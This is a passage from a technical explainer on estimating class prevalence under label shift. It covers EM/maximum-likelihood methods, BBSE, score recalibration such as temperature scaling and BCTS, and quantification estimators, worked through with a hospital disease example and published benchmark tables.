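With more classes, the multiplier has one term per class. The log-likelihood is the sum of the multiplier's logarithm over all target patients. MLLS finds the weights that maximize this sum.

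Suppose prevalence rises from 10% to 20%, so the weights are 2 and 0.89. A patient who scores 0.70 for illness has a multiplier of 1.67, which is evidence for the rise. A patient who scores 0.02 has a multiplier of 0.91, which is weak evidence against it. The evidence from five or six patients who score 0.02 cancels the evidence from one who scores 0.70.

### Adjust, average, repeat

In general no formula gives the best weights directly. Saerens and colleagues find them with expectation-maximisation (EM), which here alternates between two steps:

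1. Adjust every patient's scores to the current estimate of the prevalences, as if that estimate were known to be right.
2. Average the adjusted scores over all target patients. The averages are the new estimate.

EM usually starts from the source prevalences and stops when the estimate no longer changes. It also works with hard labels. In the source data, 47% of flagged patients and 2.4% of unflagged patients were ill, so at the second hospital, the 24% of patients who are flagged each start with a score of 0.47 and the rest with 0.024.

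| Round | Current prevalence | Flagged patient's probability of illness | Unflagged patient's probability | New prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 47.1% | 2.4% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 13.1% | 54.7% | 3.2% | 15.6% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 59.7% | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 17.3% | 62.6% | 4.4% | 18.4% |
| Limit | 20.0% | 66.7% | 5.3% | 20.0% |

The estimate reaches 19.9% after nine rounds. EM moves faster when the scores separate the classes better. One round would be enough if every score were 0 or 1. If every patient scored 0.10, the estimate would stay at 10%, because the scores would contain no information about who is ill.

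The limit of 20% matches the answer from Rogan and Gladen's formula. The two methods differ when the formula gives an impossible result. In the sample where the classifier flagged 45 of 500 patients, the formula gave −1.4%, whereas EM's estimate would fall towards zero and never go below it.

### Why there is only one peak

Saerens and colleagues warned in 2002 that EM might stop at a local maximum, a set of prevalences that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, although this never happened in their simulations. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, proved that it is not a problem. For 1,000 patients at the second hospital, the log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

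240 × log(0.10 + 0.70π) + 760 × log(0.90 − 0.70π)

Each term of the log-likelihood is the logarithm of a linear function of prevalence, so its curve never bends upwards. A sum of such curves doesn't either, so the log-likelihood cannot have two separate peaks. The same holds for any number of classes. Since no round of EM lowers the likelihood, EM converges to the maximum from any starting point that gives every class some prevalence. A class that starts at zero prevalence stays at zero, because its weight is zero in every round.

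More than one estimate can still maximize the likelihood. If two classes produce the same pattern of scores, shifting some of the estimated share of cases from one to the other leaves the likelihood unchanged. Garg and colleagues prove that for a calibrated classifier, MLLS has a unique answer under the same condition as BBSE-soft, which is that the confusion matrix built from average scores must be invertible.

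EM also needs the source prevalence, and the result depends on how one measures it. Suppose 10% of source patients are ill but their scores for illness average 12%. If the hospital enters 10%, EM will move to 12% in the first round and then higher, even if the target patients are just like the source patients. Alexandari and colleagues therefore use the average score on held-out source cases, and prove that with enough data this is the only choice that leaves the estimate unchanged when there is no shift. The evidence is mixed, however, because *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* reports experiments in which dividing the estimated prevalences by counts of the true source labels gave more accurate weights.

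### Tests on Ringnorm and medical data

Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the confusion-matrix method on Ringnorm, an artificial dataset with two classes and 20 measurements per case. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases of each class, then applied it to sets of 1,000 cases in which the share of the first class ranged from 10% to 90%. The table shows averages over ten repetitions.

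| True prevalence | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy before adjusting | Accuracy after adjusting with EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 88.6% | 89.9% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% | 89.2% | 89.8% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% |

The comparison in which EM appeared clearly better was unfair to the confusion matrix, because the researchers measured the matrix on the network's training cases. The accuracies at 10% and 90% imply a sensitivity of about 0.88 and a specificity of about 0.90 on new cases. A classifier with those rates would assign about 17.6% of cases to the first class when the true share is 10%, and about 80.4% when it is 90%. The confusion-matrix estimates were 18.1% and 80.9%, so the correction had almost no effect. This is probably because the network made very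 few errors on its training cases, so the matrix showed little to correct. A matrix measured on held-out cases, as in BBSE, should have removed most of this bias.

Overfitting also affected EM, though less. In another experiment, with a true prevalence of 20%, Saerens and colleagues reduced the training set from 1,000 cases to 100. The average gap between the network's scores and the true probabilities grew from 0.11 to 0.20, and the EM estimate from 1,000 test cases rose from 22.0% to 24.9%. Averaged over all combinations of training and test sizes, EM overestimated the prevalence by 3.3 percentage points, while the confusion matrix method overestimated it by 6.6. They concluded that the size of the test set hardly matters, but they based this on averages of ten runs, which don't show how much a single estimate from 100 cases can vary.

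On the three medical datasets, where the true prevalence was also 20%, the EM estimates were 24.8% for diabetes, 18.0% for breast cancer and 24.6% for liver disorders. The confusion matrix estimates were 31.3%, 26.2% and 21.5%, closer to the true value only for liver disorders. The choice of method made little difference to the adjusted classifier's accuracy, which was 1.9 points higher with EM for diabetes and differed by at most 0.2 points for the other two.

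Sometimes doctors want to know the prevalence itself. Saerens and colleagues describe brain tumours that contain cells of two lineages, one of which may be more likely to progress aggressively. A classifier trained on cells from pure tumours could score a few hundred cells from a mixed one, and EM would then estimate the share of each lineage. This assumes that cells of each lineage look the same in a mixed tumour as in a pure one.

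### A test based on the same likelihood

The likelihood can also be used to test whether the prevalences have changed. If all the weights are 1, every patient's multiplier is 1 and the log-likelihood is zero, so its maximum measures how much better the new prevalences fit the scores than the old ones. If the prevalences have not changed and the sample is large, twice this maximum follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of classes.

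For the second hospital's 240 flags among 1,000 patients, the likelihood-ratio statistic is 31.6, above the 6.63 needed for significance at the 1% level. The chi-square test on the same flags gave 15.0 because it allowed for sampling error in the source data. The likelihood-ratio test treats the source prevalence and the scores as exact, so a small source sample or badly calibrated scores can produce false alarms.

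On Ringnorm, the test was significant at the 1% level in all ten runs at each of the eight shifted prevalences, and in none of the ten runs without a shift. The shifts were easy to detect, since even the smallest was ten percentage points, about five standard errors for a classifier this accurate and 1,000 cases. Ten runs without a false alarm are also too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 26%.

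### What predicted labels throw away

By 2020, researchers had found that MLLS with recalibrated scores usually beat BBSE, but it was unclear why. Unlike BBSE, MLLS uses full scores instead of predicted labels and maximises a likelihood instead of solving linear equations. Garg and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences.

Under label shift, anything computed from the input has the same distribution within each class in both datasets. One can therefore choose a summary of the input and look for class weights that, when applied to the source data, make the summary's distribution match its distribution in the target data. BBSE uses the predicted label as the summary, while MLLS with calibrated scores uses the whole score vector.

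They then built a hybrid method that maximises the likelihood but uses only predicted labels. It replaces each predicted label with the proportion of each true class among the source cases that received that label, just as the EM example above replaced a flag with 0.47. These proportions are calibrated by construction, so using the confusion matrix this way is a crude form of calibration.

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on simulated bell curves, MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 100 random datasets for each setting. The hybrid performed about as well as BBSE in every setting. MLLS with full scores beat both, with a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower, and its advantage was greatest for severe shifts. The benefit therefore comes from using the full scores, not from using maximum likelihood. If the hybrid and BBSE use the same source counts, they give the same answer unless BBSE produces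 a negative prevalence.

The bell-curve classifier from the second hospital shows how much information the predicted labels lose, and why severe shifts matter. If its scores are perfectly calibrated and its error rates are known exactly, 500 patients with full scores give as precise an estimate at 20% prevalence as about 620 patients with only predicted labels. At 1% prevalence, it takes about 1,850 patients with only predicted labels to match them. When the disease is that rare, more than nine in ten patients flagged as ill are healthy, so a flag is weak evidence of illness. A very high score is still strong evidence, but the predicted label groups it with the doubtful cases.

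Garg and colleagues also directly varied how much information the scores carried. On the simulated bell curves, where they knew the true probabilities, they sorted the scores into bins of equal size and replaced each score with its bin's average. With more bins, the error fell and the likelihood had a sharper peak. They measured sharpness by the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature of the peak in its flattest direction. This eigenvalue was 0.195 for the hybrid with predicted labels, well below its value for four or more bins.

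If a hospital uses too many bins, each bin contains few labelled cases, and the hospital's estimate of the bin's average becomes unreliable. Precise Quantifier's four score groups are a compromise between predicted labels and full scores.

MLLS also assumes that the whole distribution of scores within each class stays the same, whereas BBSE assumes only that the error rates do. The scanner that raises healthy patients' scores from 0.1 to 0.4 would leave the hard-label BBSE estimate unchanged but increase the MLLS estimate. The accuracy of MLLS also depends on how well the classifier is calibrated. The error bound of Garg and colleagues has one term that shrinks as the target sample grows and another, proportional to the calibration error, that does not.

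### Adding a prior on the prevalences

With hundreds of classes, even full scores may leave the prevalences of rare classes poorly determined. In *Label Shift Estimation for Class-Imbalance Problem* (2024), Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues add a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over possible sets of prevalences. Their method, *maximum a posteriori label shift* (MAPLS), changes only the averaging step of EM. In the simplest version, with K classes,

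new prevalence = λ × average adjusted score + (1 − λ) / K

If λ is 1, this is ordinary EM. A smaller λ pulls the estimate towards equal prevalences, as if the sample contained extra imaginary cases of every class. The prior also guarantees a unique estimate, even when more than one estimate maximizes the likelihood.

Equal prevalences are a poor guess for most diseases. With λ at 0.9 and 500 patients, the prior adds about 28 imaginary ill patients and 28 imaginary healthy ones, and the second hospital's estimate rises from 20% to 26%. A 90:10 average of 20% and 50% would add three points. The actual rise is almost twice that because every round adjusts the scores to a prevalence that the prior has already raised. The full version of MAPLS allows other priors, so a hospital could centre the prior on the disease's national prevalence.

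Ye and colleagues first run ordinary EM, then set λ with a rule of thumb. The rule is meant to strengthen the prior when the source classes are very unequal in size, since classifiers trained on such data tend to be less reliable. It is also meant to do so when the EM estimate is far from the source prevalences or close to equal prevalences for all classes. They report that MAPLS consistently beat earlier methods on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Places, three image collections with at least 100 classes each, and on versions of them with very unequal class sizes.

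In *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, Hu and Barria (2025) object that this rule is too rigid because it gives every class the same prior. Their method gives each class its own prior parameter and updates these parameters together with the prevalences. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it reduced the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the estimated prevalences are from the true ones, by up to 40% compared with the best existing methods. The method is somewhat circular, because it learns the prior from the estimate that the prior is supposed to restrain. A Dirichlet prior fits a single set of prevalences better the more narrowly it concentrates around them, so how much it still restrains the estimate depends on the details of the update.

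### Adding one case at a time

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* replaces EM's repeated averaging with a method called LEIP, which counts labels:

1. Select the target cases with the highest top scores and count their predicted labels. The share of cases to select equals the lowest sensitivity, or recall, of any class in the labelled data. If the worst class has a recall of 85%, LEIP starts with the most confident 85% of cases.
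2. Go through the remaining cases from most to least confident. Adjust each case's scores to the prevalences counted so far, add its most likely label to the count, and update the prevalences.
3. Adjust all the original scores to the final prevalences and count the most likely labels once more.

The idea is that the most confident predictions are nearly always right, so they give a good first estimate for deciding the uncertain cases. Because LEIP uses only the most likely label, a miscalibrated score does harm only if it changes which label scores highest.

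The next table shows results for CIFAR-10, with 2,500 labelled cases for calibration and for the confusion matrix. The figures are mean squared errors in the weights, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over 50 simulated shifts. Bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS) recalibrates a classifier using one temperature for all classes and a separate bias for each class.

| Scores | Shift | RLLS | EM | LEIP |
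|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | Severe (α = 0.1) | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| BCTS | Severe (α = 0.1) | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| BCTS | Moderate (α = 1) | 1.47 | 1.23 | 0.57 |
| BCTS | Mild (α = 10) | 1.38 | 1.15 | 0.33 |

LEIP had a lower error than EM in every row, but with uncalibrated scores and a severe shift, RLLS had less than half the error of either. LEIP's advantage over EM was smaller on MNIST with BCTS and 1,500 labelled cases, where its error was 0.28 against EM's 0.30 for severe shifts and 0.53 against 0.65 for mild ones.

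LEIP depends on the classifiers being accurate, as these were. Suppose we adjusted the bell-curve scores at the second hospital to the true prevalence of 20%. Counting the most likely labels, as LEIP does in its last step, would then give 17% ill, however many patients there were, because more ill patients than healthy ones would get the wrong label. Averaging the adjusted scores, as EM does, would give 20%. EM is therefore safer when many cases are doubtful, as long as the scores are well calibrated.

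More accurate weights did not always produce a more useful classifier either. Under severe shifts, adjusting the CIFAR-10 and MNIST scores with the estimated weights raised accuracy slightly but greatly reduced average recall over the classes. Recall dropped on the rare classes, as it had in the satellite image.

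## How much error does poor calibration cause?

MLLS assumes that the model's scores are correct probabilities. If the model gives each patient in a group a 95% chance of illness, MLLS uses 95% even if only 84% of them are ill. BBSE avoids this problem because it measures the model's error rates on labelled source cases.

### Three kinds of calibration

*Top-label* calibration concerns only the highest score. Of the cases whose top score is 0.90, 90% must belong to the class that received it. This can hide large errors. Suppose a model scores 100 patients 0.90 for "ill", of whom 80 are ill, and another 100 patients 0.90 for "healthy", all of whom are healthy. The top label is right for 180 of the 200 patients, or 90%, but the illness scores are too high in both groups, at 0.90 where 80% are ill and 0.10 where none are.

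*Per-class* calibration (also called marginal or classwise) rules this out by checking each class separately. Of the cases that score 0.90 for illness, 90% must be ill, and of those that score 0.10, 10% must be. Canonical calibration requires that, among cases with the same vector of scores, the share in each class match that class's score. With two classes it is the same as per-class calibration, because one score determines the other.

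MLLS needs canonical calibration. Garg and colleagues prove that canonical calibration and an invertible confusion matrix are together sufficient for the estimate to approach the true weights as the target sample grows. They also show that per-class calibration is not enough, using a counterexample with three classes and six equally common kinds of input. One kind gets the scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, but its true class frequencies are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. Another gets 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, with true frequencies of 0, 0.8 and 0.2. Both kinds score 0.1 for the first class, and on average 10% of their inputs belong to it, so the errors cancel. Errors cancel this way for every class and every score, so the classifier is calibrated per class even though its scores are wrong for individual kinds of input.

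If the true target prevalences are 80%, 10% and 10%, MLLS converges to about 80.2%, 8.5% and 11.3%, and adding more cases does not remove the error. (The weights printed in the paper correspond to 83.5%, 8.0% and 8.4%, which do not maximise the likelihood in this example, but the conclusion is the same.) The error is small here because the scores are nearly right.

### Two sources of error

In simplified form, the bound of Garg and colleagues is

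error in the weights ≤ (1/σ) × [A/√m + C × calibration error]

Here m is the number of target cases, and A and C are constants. The calibration error is the typical distance between a score vector and the true class frequencies among the source cases with that score vector. As before, σ measures how sharply the likelihood peaks in its flattest direction. When the classes are hard to separate, σ is small, which makes both terms larger.

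Quadrupling the number of target cases halves the first term but leaves the second unchanged. A hospital with badly calibrated scores therefore eventually stops improving its estimate by adding patients. Recalibration reduces the second term but has its own error, which Garg and colleagues again divide in two. One part is the smallest calibration error the chosen method could achieve with unlimited data. The other comes from fitting the method to n labelled cases and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

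A tighter version of the bound averages the calibration error over target cases instead of source cases. The difference matters when a class is rare in the source data and common in the target data. Bad scores for that class would barely affect the calibration error measured at the first hospital, but could greatly affect the estimate at the second.

The bound does not give the constants, so a hospital cannot use it to work out how large its error will be. The hospital can instead use Garg and colleagues' two-class example.

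### A model that is right 84% of the time

Suppose a measurement is normally distributed in each of two classes, with means two standard deviations apart. A model assigns cases above the midpoint to class one and the rest to class two, so it is right 84.1% of the time in each class. The model was trained on balanced data and gives every prediction the same confidence, q. In the target data, 90% of cases belong to class one.

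The model assigns 0.841 × 0.90 + 0.159 × 0.10, or 77.3%, of the target cases to class one. MLLS assumes that the model is right with probability q, so at a prevalence of π it would expect this share to be

q × π + (1 − q) × (1 − π)

The likelihood is highest where the expected share equals the observed one, which gives

π = (0.773 − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1)

This is Rogan and Gladen's formula with the stated confidence, q, in place of the measured sensitivity and specificity. If q is 0.841, the estimated prevalence is 90%. If q is 0.95, the estimate is 0.723/0.90, or 80%. If q is 0.70, the formula gives 0.473/0.40, or 118%, and MLLS returns 100%, the highest prevalence it allows. BBSE would return 90% in all three cases.

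The same calculation for other target prevalences gives:

| Stated confidence | Estimate if 50% are class one | Estimate if 60% are | Estimate if 90% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 57% | 78% |
| 95% | 50% | 58% | 80% |
| 84.1% (correct) | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 70% | 50% | 67% | 118%, cut to 100% |

Rearranging the formula shows the pattern. Until the estimate reaches 0% or 100%,

estimated shift = true shift × (2 × accuracy − 1) / (2 × stated confidence − 1)

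where both shifts are distances from the source prevalence of 50%. An overconfident model therefore makes every shift look smaller than it is, and an underconfident one exaggerates it. (The formula in the paper has the confidence and its complement swapped.) Modern neural networks are usually overconfident, so without recalibration they would tend to underestimate shifts.

When there is no label shift, the error is zero however overconfident the model is, because it is equally overconfident about both classes. If it were overconfident about only one class, that class could appear to have become more common even if its frequency had not changed.

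### One temperature, or a bias for each class

The usual remedy is to adjust the scores with a simple formula fitted on labelled source cases held out from training. A neural network computes a number for each class, called a *logit*, and softmax turns the logits into scores. The methods below change the logit z of class j and then apply softmax again.

| Method | New logit | Parameters for ten classes |
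|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | z/T | 1 |
| No-bias vector scaling | Wⱼ × z | 10 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS) | z/T + bⱼ | 11 |
| Vector scaling | Wⱼ × z + bⱼ | 20 |

All four set their parameters by minimising the *negative log-likelihood*, the average of −log(score of the true class). A hospital that receives only scores from its vendor can use the logarithms of those scores as logits.

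A temperature above 1 makes all the scores less extreme. With two classes, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so 95% becomes 81%. In the example above, a temperature of about 1.8 would turn 95% into 84% and correct the estimate completely.

However, temperature scaling cannot correct a model that favours one class. Suppose a developer trains a disease classifier on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, but only 10% of patients at the first hospital are ill. A patient there who scores 0.50 has a 10% chance of illness, but the score stays at 0.50 because equal logits stay equal at any temperature. BCTS can correct this by giving illness a bias of −log 9, which divides every patient's odds of illness by nine.

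When the biases minimise the negative log-likelihood, they also make the average score for each class equal that class's share of the calibration data. Alexandari and colleagues, who introduced BCTS, compared average scores with true class shares on separate CIFAR-10 images. The two methods with biases had significantly smaller gaps than the two without.

Temperature scaling became popular partly because of how researchers measured calibration. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) groups cases by their top score and averages the gap between score and accuracy, so it measures only top-label calibration. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling with 8,000 labelled images reduced the ECE from 2.7% to 1.0%, almost as low as the 0.9% for BCTS. The next results show that the ECE is a poor guide to how well a method works for estimating prevalence.

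### Tests on photographs and retinal scans

Alexandari and colleagues combined each recalibration method with EM, BBSE and RLLS. For each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained ten networks and held back 10,000 training images. They used samples of these images to recalibrate the scores and measure the confusion matrices. They then drew target samples of the same size as the held-back samples, but with shifted prevalences. They ran each setting 100 times.

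Another test used a public network that grades photographs of the retina from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe diabetic retinopathy). Healthy images made up 73% of the source data and either 50% or 90% of the shifted data.

The table gives the median squared error in the weights for the largest sample in each experiment. BBSE and RLLS use average scores here, recalibrated with BCTS.

| Data and shift | EM, uncalibrated | EM, temperature | EM, BCTS | EM, vector scaling | BBSE | RLLS |
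|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, severe (α = 0.1) | 0.0080 | 0.0069 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |
| CIFAR-10, mild (α = 10) | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| CIFAR-100, severe (α = 0.1) | 1.716 | 0.305 | 0.116 | 0.086 | 0.304 | 0.236 |
| CIFAR-100, mild (α = 10) | 0.363 | 0.139 | 0.088 | 0.090 | 0.097 | 0.073 |
| Retinas, 50% healthy | 0.197 | 0.209 | 0.195 | 0.216 | 0.464 | 0.423 |
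| Retinas, 90% healthy | 0.057 | 0.053 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.022 |

On CIFAR-10 under severe shift, temperature scaling barely reduced EM's error, but temperature scaling with class biases (BCTS) reduced it about thirtyfold. Soft BBSE had an error of 0.0009 even without recalibration, so EM was much less accurate than BBSE when the scores were uncalibrated, but much more accurate with BCTS.

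The CIFAR-10 errors were all small in practice. Each class made up 10% of the source data, so a squared weight error of 0.0080 means a typical prevalence estimate was off by about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.15 points for BCTS. On CIFAR-100, the uncalibrated scores were useless because the typical error was 1.3 points and the average class makes up only 1% of the data.

RLLS did better than EM in one part of the table, CIFAR-100 under mild shift, and only with large samples. With 7,000 images, EM with BCTS still had the lower error, 0.092 against 0.109 for RLLS. When the sample grew to 10,000, the error of RLLS fell by a third and that of EM by only 5%. We would expect this from the bound if calibration error, rather than sampling error, limited EM. RLLS also tended to beat EM when the scores were uncalibrated.

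The retina results depended on the direction of the shift. When the share of healthy images rose to 90%, BCTS reduced EM's error to less than a fifth of its uncalibrated level. Recalibration made little difference when the share fell to 50%, but even with uncalibrated scores EM had less than half the error of the other methods. The diseased grades were more common in that case, and the rarer ones had few labelled examples, so sampling error was probably the main problem.

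Better weights also improved the adjusted classifier, though by less. The next table shows the median gain in accuracy over the unadjusted scores, in percentage points, for the same sample sizes.

| Data and shift | Uncalibrated | Temperature | BCTS | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, severe | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10, mild | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100, severe | 14.2 | 24.9 | 24.3 | 24.5 |
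| CIFAR-100, mild | 11.9 | 20.9 | 21.1 | 21.2 |
| Retinas, 50% healthy | 2.2 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Retinas, 90% healthy | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The CIFAR-100 gains are suspiciously large. Under the mild shift, a typical class became only about a third more or less common, and the same degree of shift on CIFAR-10 allowed a gain of less than one percentage point. It is hard to see how such a mild shift could make another fifth of the CIFAR-100 predictions correct.

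A hospital can choose a recalibration method using source data alone, and negative log-likelihood is a better criterion for this than ECE. Alexandari and colleagues tested both criteria on CIFAR-10 with one class raised to 90% of the target data. With 8,000 images, choosing the method with the lowest negative log-likelihood in each run gave a median squared weight error of 0.0007. Choosing by ECE gave 0.042, about 60 times as much, because temperature scaling often had the lowest ECE.

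### Which source prevalence to use

EM divides by the source prevalences, which Alexandari and colleagues estimate by averaging the classifier's scores on held-out source cases. In their retina experiments with temperature scaling and 1,500 labelled images, adjusting the classifier this way raised accuracy by 2.7 points when 50% of the target images were healthy and by 2.1 points when 90% were. When the prevalences came from counting the true labels instead, the adjustment lowered accuracy by 65 and 92 points, respectively.

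EM can fail this badly because it compounds the same error every round. In an extreme case, 2% of patients have a disease but the model gives everyone a score of 4% for it. If a hospital enters the true 2% as the training prevalence, the first round raises the estimate to 4%, the second to 8% and the third to 15%. The odds roughly double each round, and the estimate climbs towards 100%. If the hospital enters 4% instead, the weight stays at 1, so EM correctly leaves the scores unchanged. Informative scores would limit this growth, but rare classes would remain vulnerable because a small absolute error can double their estimated prevalence.

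With BCTS or vector scaling, both ways of setting the source prevalences gave the same median gains. This is expected because their bias terms make the average scores match the class shares in the calibration data.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* reports contrary results for methods without bias terms. On MNIST, with 1,500 labelled cases and a severe shift, uncalibrated EM had a squared weight error of 0.0030 with its estimates divided by average scores. Dividing by label counts instead reduced the error to 0.0003, as low as with BCTS. On CIFAR-10, with 2,500 labelled cases, the same change reduced the error for temperature scaling from 0.0095 to 0.0025.

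The two findings may be compatible. The collapse on the retina images came from using counts inside EM, while the second paper describes a change in the final division, which turns prevalences into weights. If the second paper's EM runs also used counts, dividing their results by average scores would have mixed two definitions of source prevalence and added an error. Either way, a hospital should use the same source prevalence figure inside EM and in the final division. With BCTS, the choice between counts and average scores hardly matters, and the second paper also reports the same CIFAR-10 error for EM with either one.

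### Can a method need less calibration?

The same paper claims that its method, LEIP, relies on a weaker kind of calibration, because it needs only the top label to be right after each adjustment for prevalence. The researchers acknowledge that getting the top label right at every possible prevalence would require fully correct scores, but they argue that less accurate scores are enough for most realistic shifts.

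Their main results do not show much practical benefit from this. The squared weight errors below, multiplied by 1,000, are for CIFAR-10 with a severe shift and 2,500 labelled cases.

| Recalibration | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| Temperature scaling | 9.53 | 7.57 |
| Vector scaling | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Vector scaling reduced the error of both methods about sixteenfold, so LEIP gained as much from good calibration as EM did.

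Recalibration needs enough labelled cases. With 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and a mild shift, BCTS increased EM's error from 3.0 to 3.9. More flexible methods, such as vector scaling, can need more data. On MNIST with a severe shift and 500 labelled cases, EM's error was 1.4 with BCTS and 4.5 with vector scaling, but with 1,500 cases the two were nearly equal. On CIFAR-10 with a severe shift, however, vector scaling was better than BCTS even with 1,000 cases.

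### Checking calibration without new diagnoses

Scores calibrated at the first hospital are wrong at the second until someone adjusts them for prevalence. In a two-class example from Podkopaev and Ramdas, estimated weights corrected the scores almost as well as the true weights did.

Under label shift, one can also measure the error in the scores without target labels. Weighting each labelled source case by its class's weight makes the source data resemble the target data. In the running example, this raises the share of flagged patients who are ill from 47% to 67%, so a score of 0.47 is 20 points too low for them. The gap is about three points for unflagged patients, and the average gap across all patients at the second hospital is about seven points.

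*Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) estimates the canonical calibration error on unlabelled target data, and its estimator extends to the per-class error. The method assumes that the target data contain no new classes. In *LaSCal* (2024), Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues propose a label-free estimator that is *consistent* under label shift, meaning that it approaches the true calibration error as the samples grow. They use it to recalibrate a model for the target data without changing its accuracy. Earlier estimators needed target labels or assumed covariate shift.

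*Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) calibrates networks that have already been adapted to new data. It measures accuracy on the source data, modifies that figure to estimate accuracy on the target data, and adjusts the network's confidence to match. The researchers report that this works much better than methods based on importance weights. But matching confidence to accuracy calibrates only the top label's probability, so it does not provide the canonical calibration that MLLS needs.

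If the weights come from MLLS, miscalibrated scores can distort the same weights that are used to detect the miscalibration. A hospital can avoid this by recalibrating on source data first or by taking the weights from BBSE. Another option, used in *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift* (Jeong, An and colleagues, 2026), is to estimate the class proportions with a separate calibrated classifier, used only for that purpose, and adapt the main classifier to them.

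## What has research on counting classes found about which estimators work?

*Quantification* is the branch of machine learning that estimates how many items belong to each class, rather than which ones. A hospital planning its beds for next winter, for example, needs to know how many patients will be ill, but not who they will be. Moreo, González and del Coz (2024), in *Kernel Density Estimation for Multiclass Quantification*, mention uses such as measuring the share of tweets that are positive about a topic, the mix of plankton species in a water sample and the causes of death in a population. *Evaluation Measures for Quantification* (2018) describes how quantification went from a by-product of classification to a task of its own.

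Several methods have one name in this field and another in research on label shift. "Adjusted classify and count" is BBSE with hard outputs, its probabilistic version is BBSE-soft, and SLD and EMQ are both names for the EM algorithm of Saerens and colleagues.

### Why counting the flags gives the wrong total

The simplest estimator, *classify and count*, reports the share of cases that the classifier assigns to each class. In the running example, false alarms add 0.10 × (1 − π) to the count and missed cases subtract 0.20 × π, where π is the prevalence. The bias is therefore

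0.10 × (1 − π) − 0.20 × π = 0.10 − 0.30π

The count is too high when fewer than a third of patients are ill and too low when more are. A better classifier has a smaller bias, but the bias can still be large compared with a low prevalence:

| True prevalence | Count with sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.90 | Count with both at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.7% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 17% | 14% |
| 20% | 24% | 23% |
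| 60% | 52% | 59% |

A classifier that makes more errors can give a more accurate count. If sensitivity fell to 0.60 at the second hospital, as in the earlier example with milder disease, the 80 missed cases would cancel the 80 false alarms and the count would be correct.

Even if a developer moves the cut-off until the count is right on the source data, the count will be biased towards the training prevalence after a shift. It changes by only J points for every point of change in prevalence, where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich, 2021) calls this result Forman's theorem, after the computer scientist George Forman. Averaging calibrated scores has the same weakness. At the second hospital it gives 13.1%, the same estimate as EM's first round.

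### Choosing the cut-off for the sake of the count

Rogan and Gladen's formula removes the bias but divides by J. If a developer trains a classifier on data where only 5% of cases are positive, it may flag almost nobody at the usual cut-off of 0.50. J is then close to zero and the estimate is mostly noise. Forman suggested choosing a different cut-off, measuring sensitivity and specificity there on source data, and then applying the formula. Schumacher and colleagues describe four of his rules:

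- **Max** uses the cut-off with the largest J.
- **X** uses the cut-off where the false-alarm rate equals the share of ill patients missed.
- **T50** uses the cut-off where sensitivity is about 50%.
- **Median Sweep** calculates an estimate at every cut-off and takes the median. Forman recommended leaving out cut-offs where J is below 0.25.

The largest J does not always give the most precise estimate. For the bell-curve classifier at the second hospital, Max would raise J from 0.70 to 0.71, while T50 would lower it to 0.48. With 500 patients and known error rates, the standard errors are nearly equal at a prevalence of 20%, at 2.8 points for Max and 2.9 for T50. At a prevalence of 1%, they are 2.3 points for Max and 1.4 for T50. T50 is more precise there because nearly everyone is healthy, and it wrongly flags only 1.7% of healthy patients, compared with 14% for Max.

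### Matching histograms of scores

HDy, which González-Castro and colleagues published in 2013, compares histograms of the scores. It builds one from the scores of ill source patients, one from those of healthy source patients and one from those of all target patients. It then looks for the mixture of the first two that best matches the third. Suppose the scores fall into three bins:

| Score | Ill, source | Healthy, source | All, target |
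|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 70% | 58% |
| Middle | 30% | 20% | 22% |
| High | 60% | 10% | 20% |

For a candidate prevalence π, each bin of the mixture holds π × (share of the ill) + (1 − π) × (share of the healthy). HDy chooses the π that minimises the *Hellinger distance*,

√(1 − sum over bins of √(mixture share × target share))

The distance is zero if the two histograms are identical. In this example they are identical at a prevalence of 20%, while 10% and 30% both give a distance of about 0.05. In real samples no prevalence fits every bin exactly, so HDy returns the closest fit. With only two bins it gives the same answer as Rogan and Gladen's formula, unless the formula gives a prevalence below 0% or above 100%.

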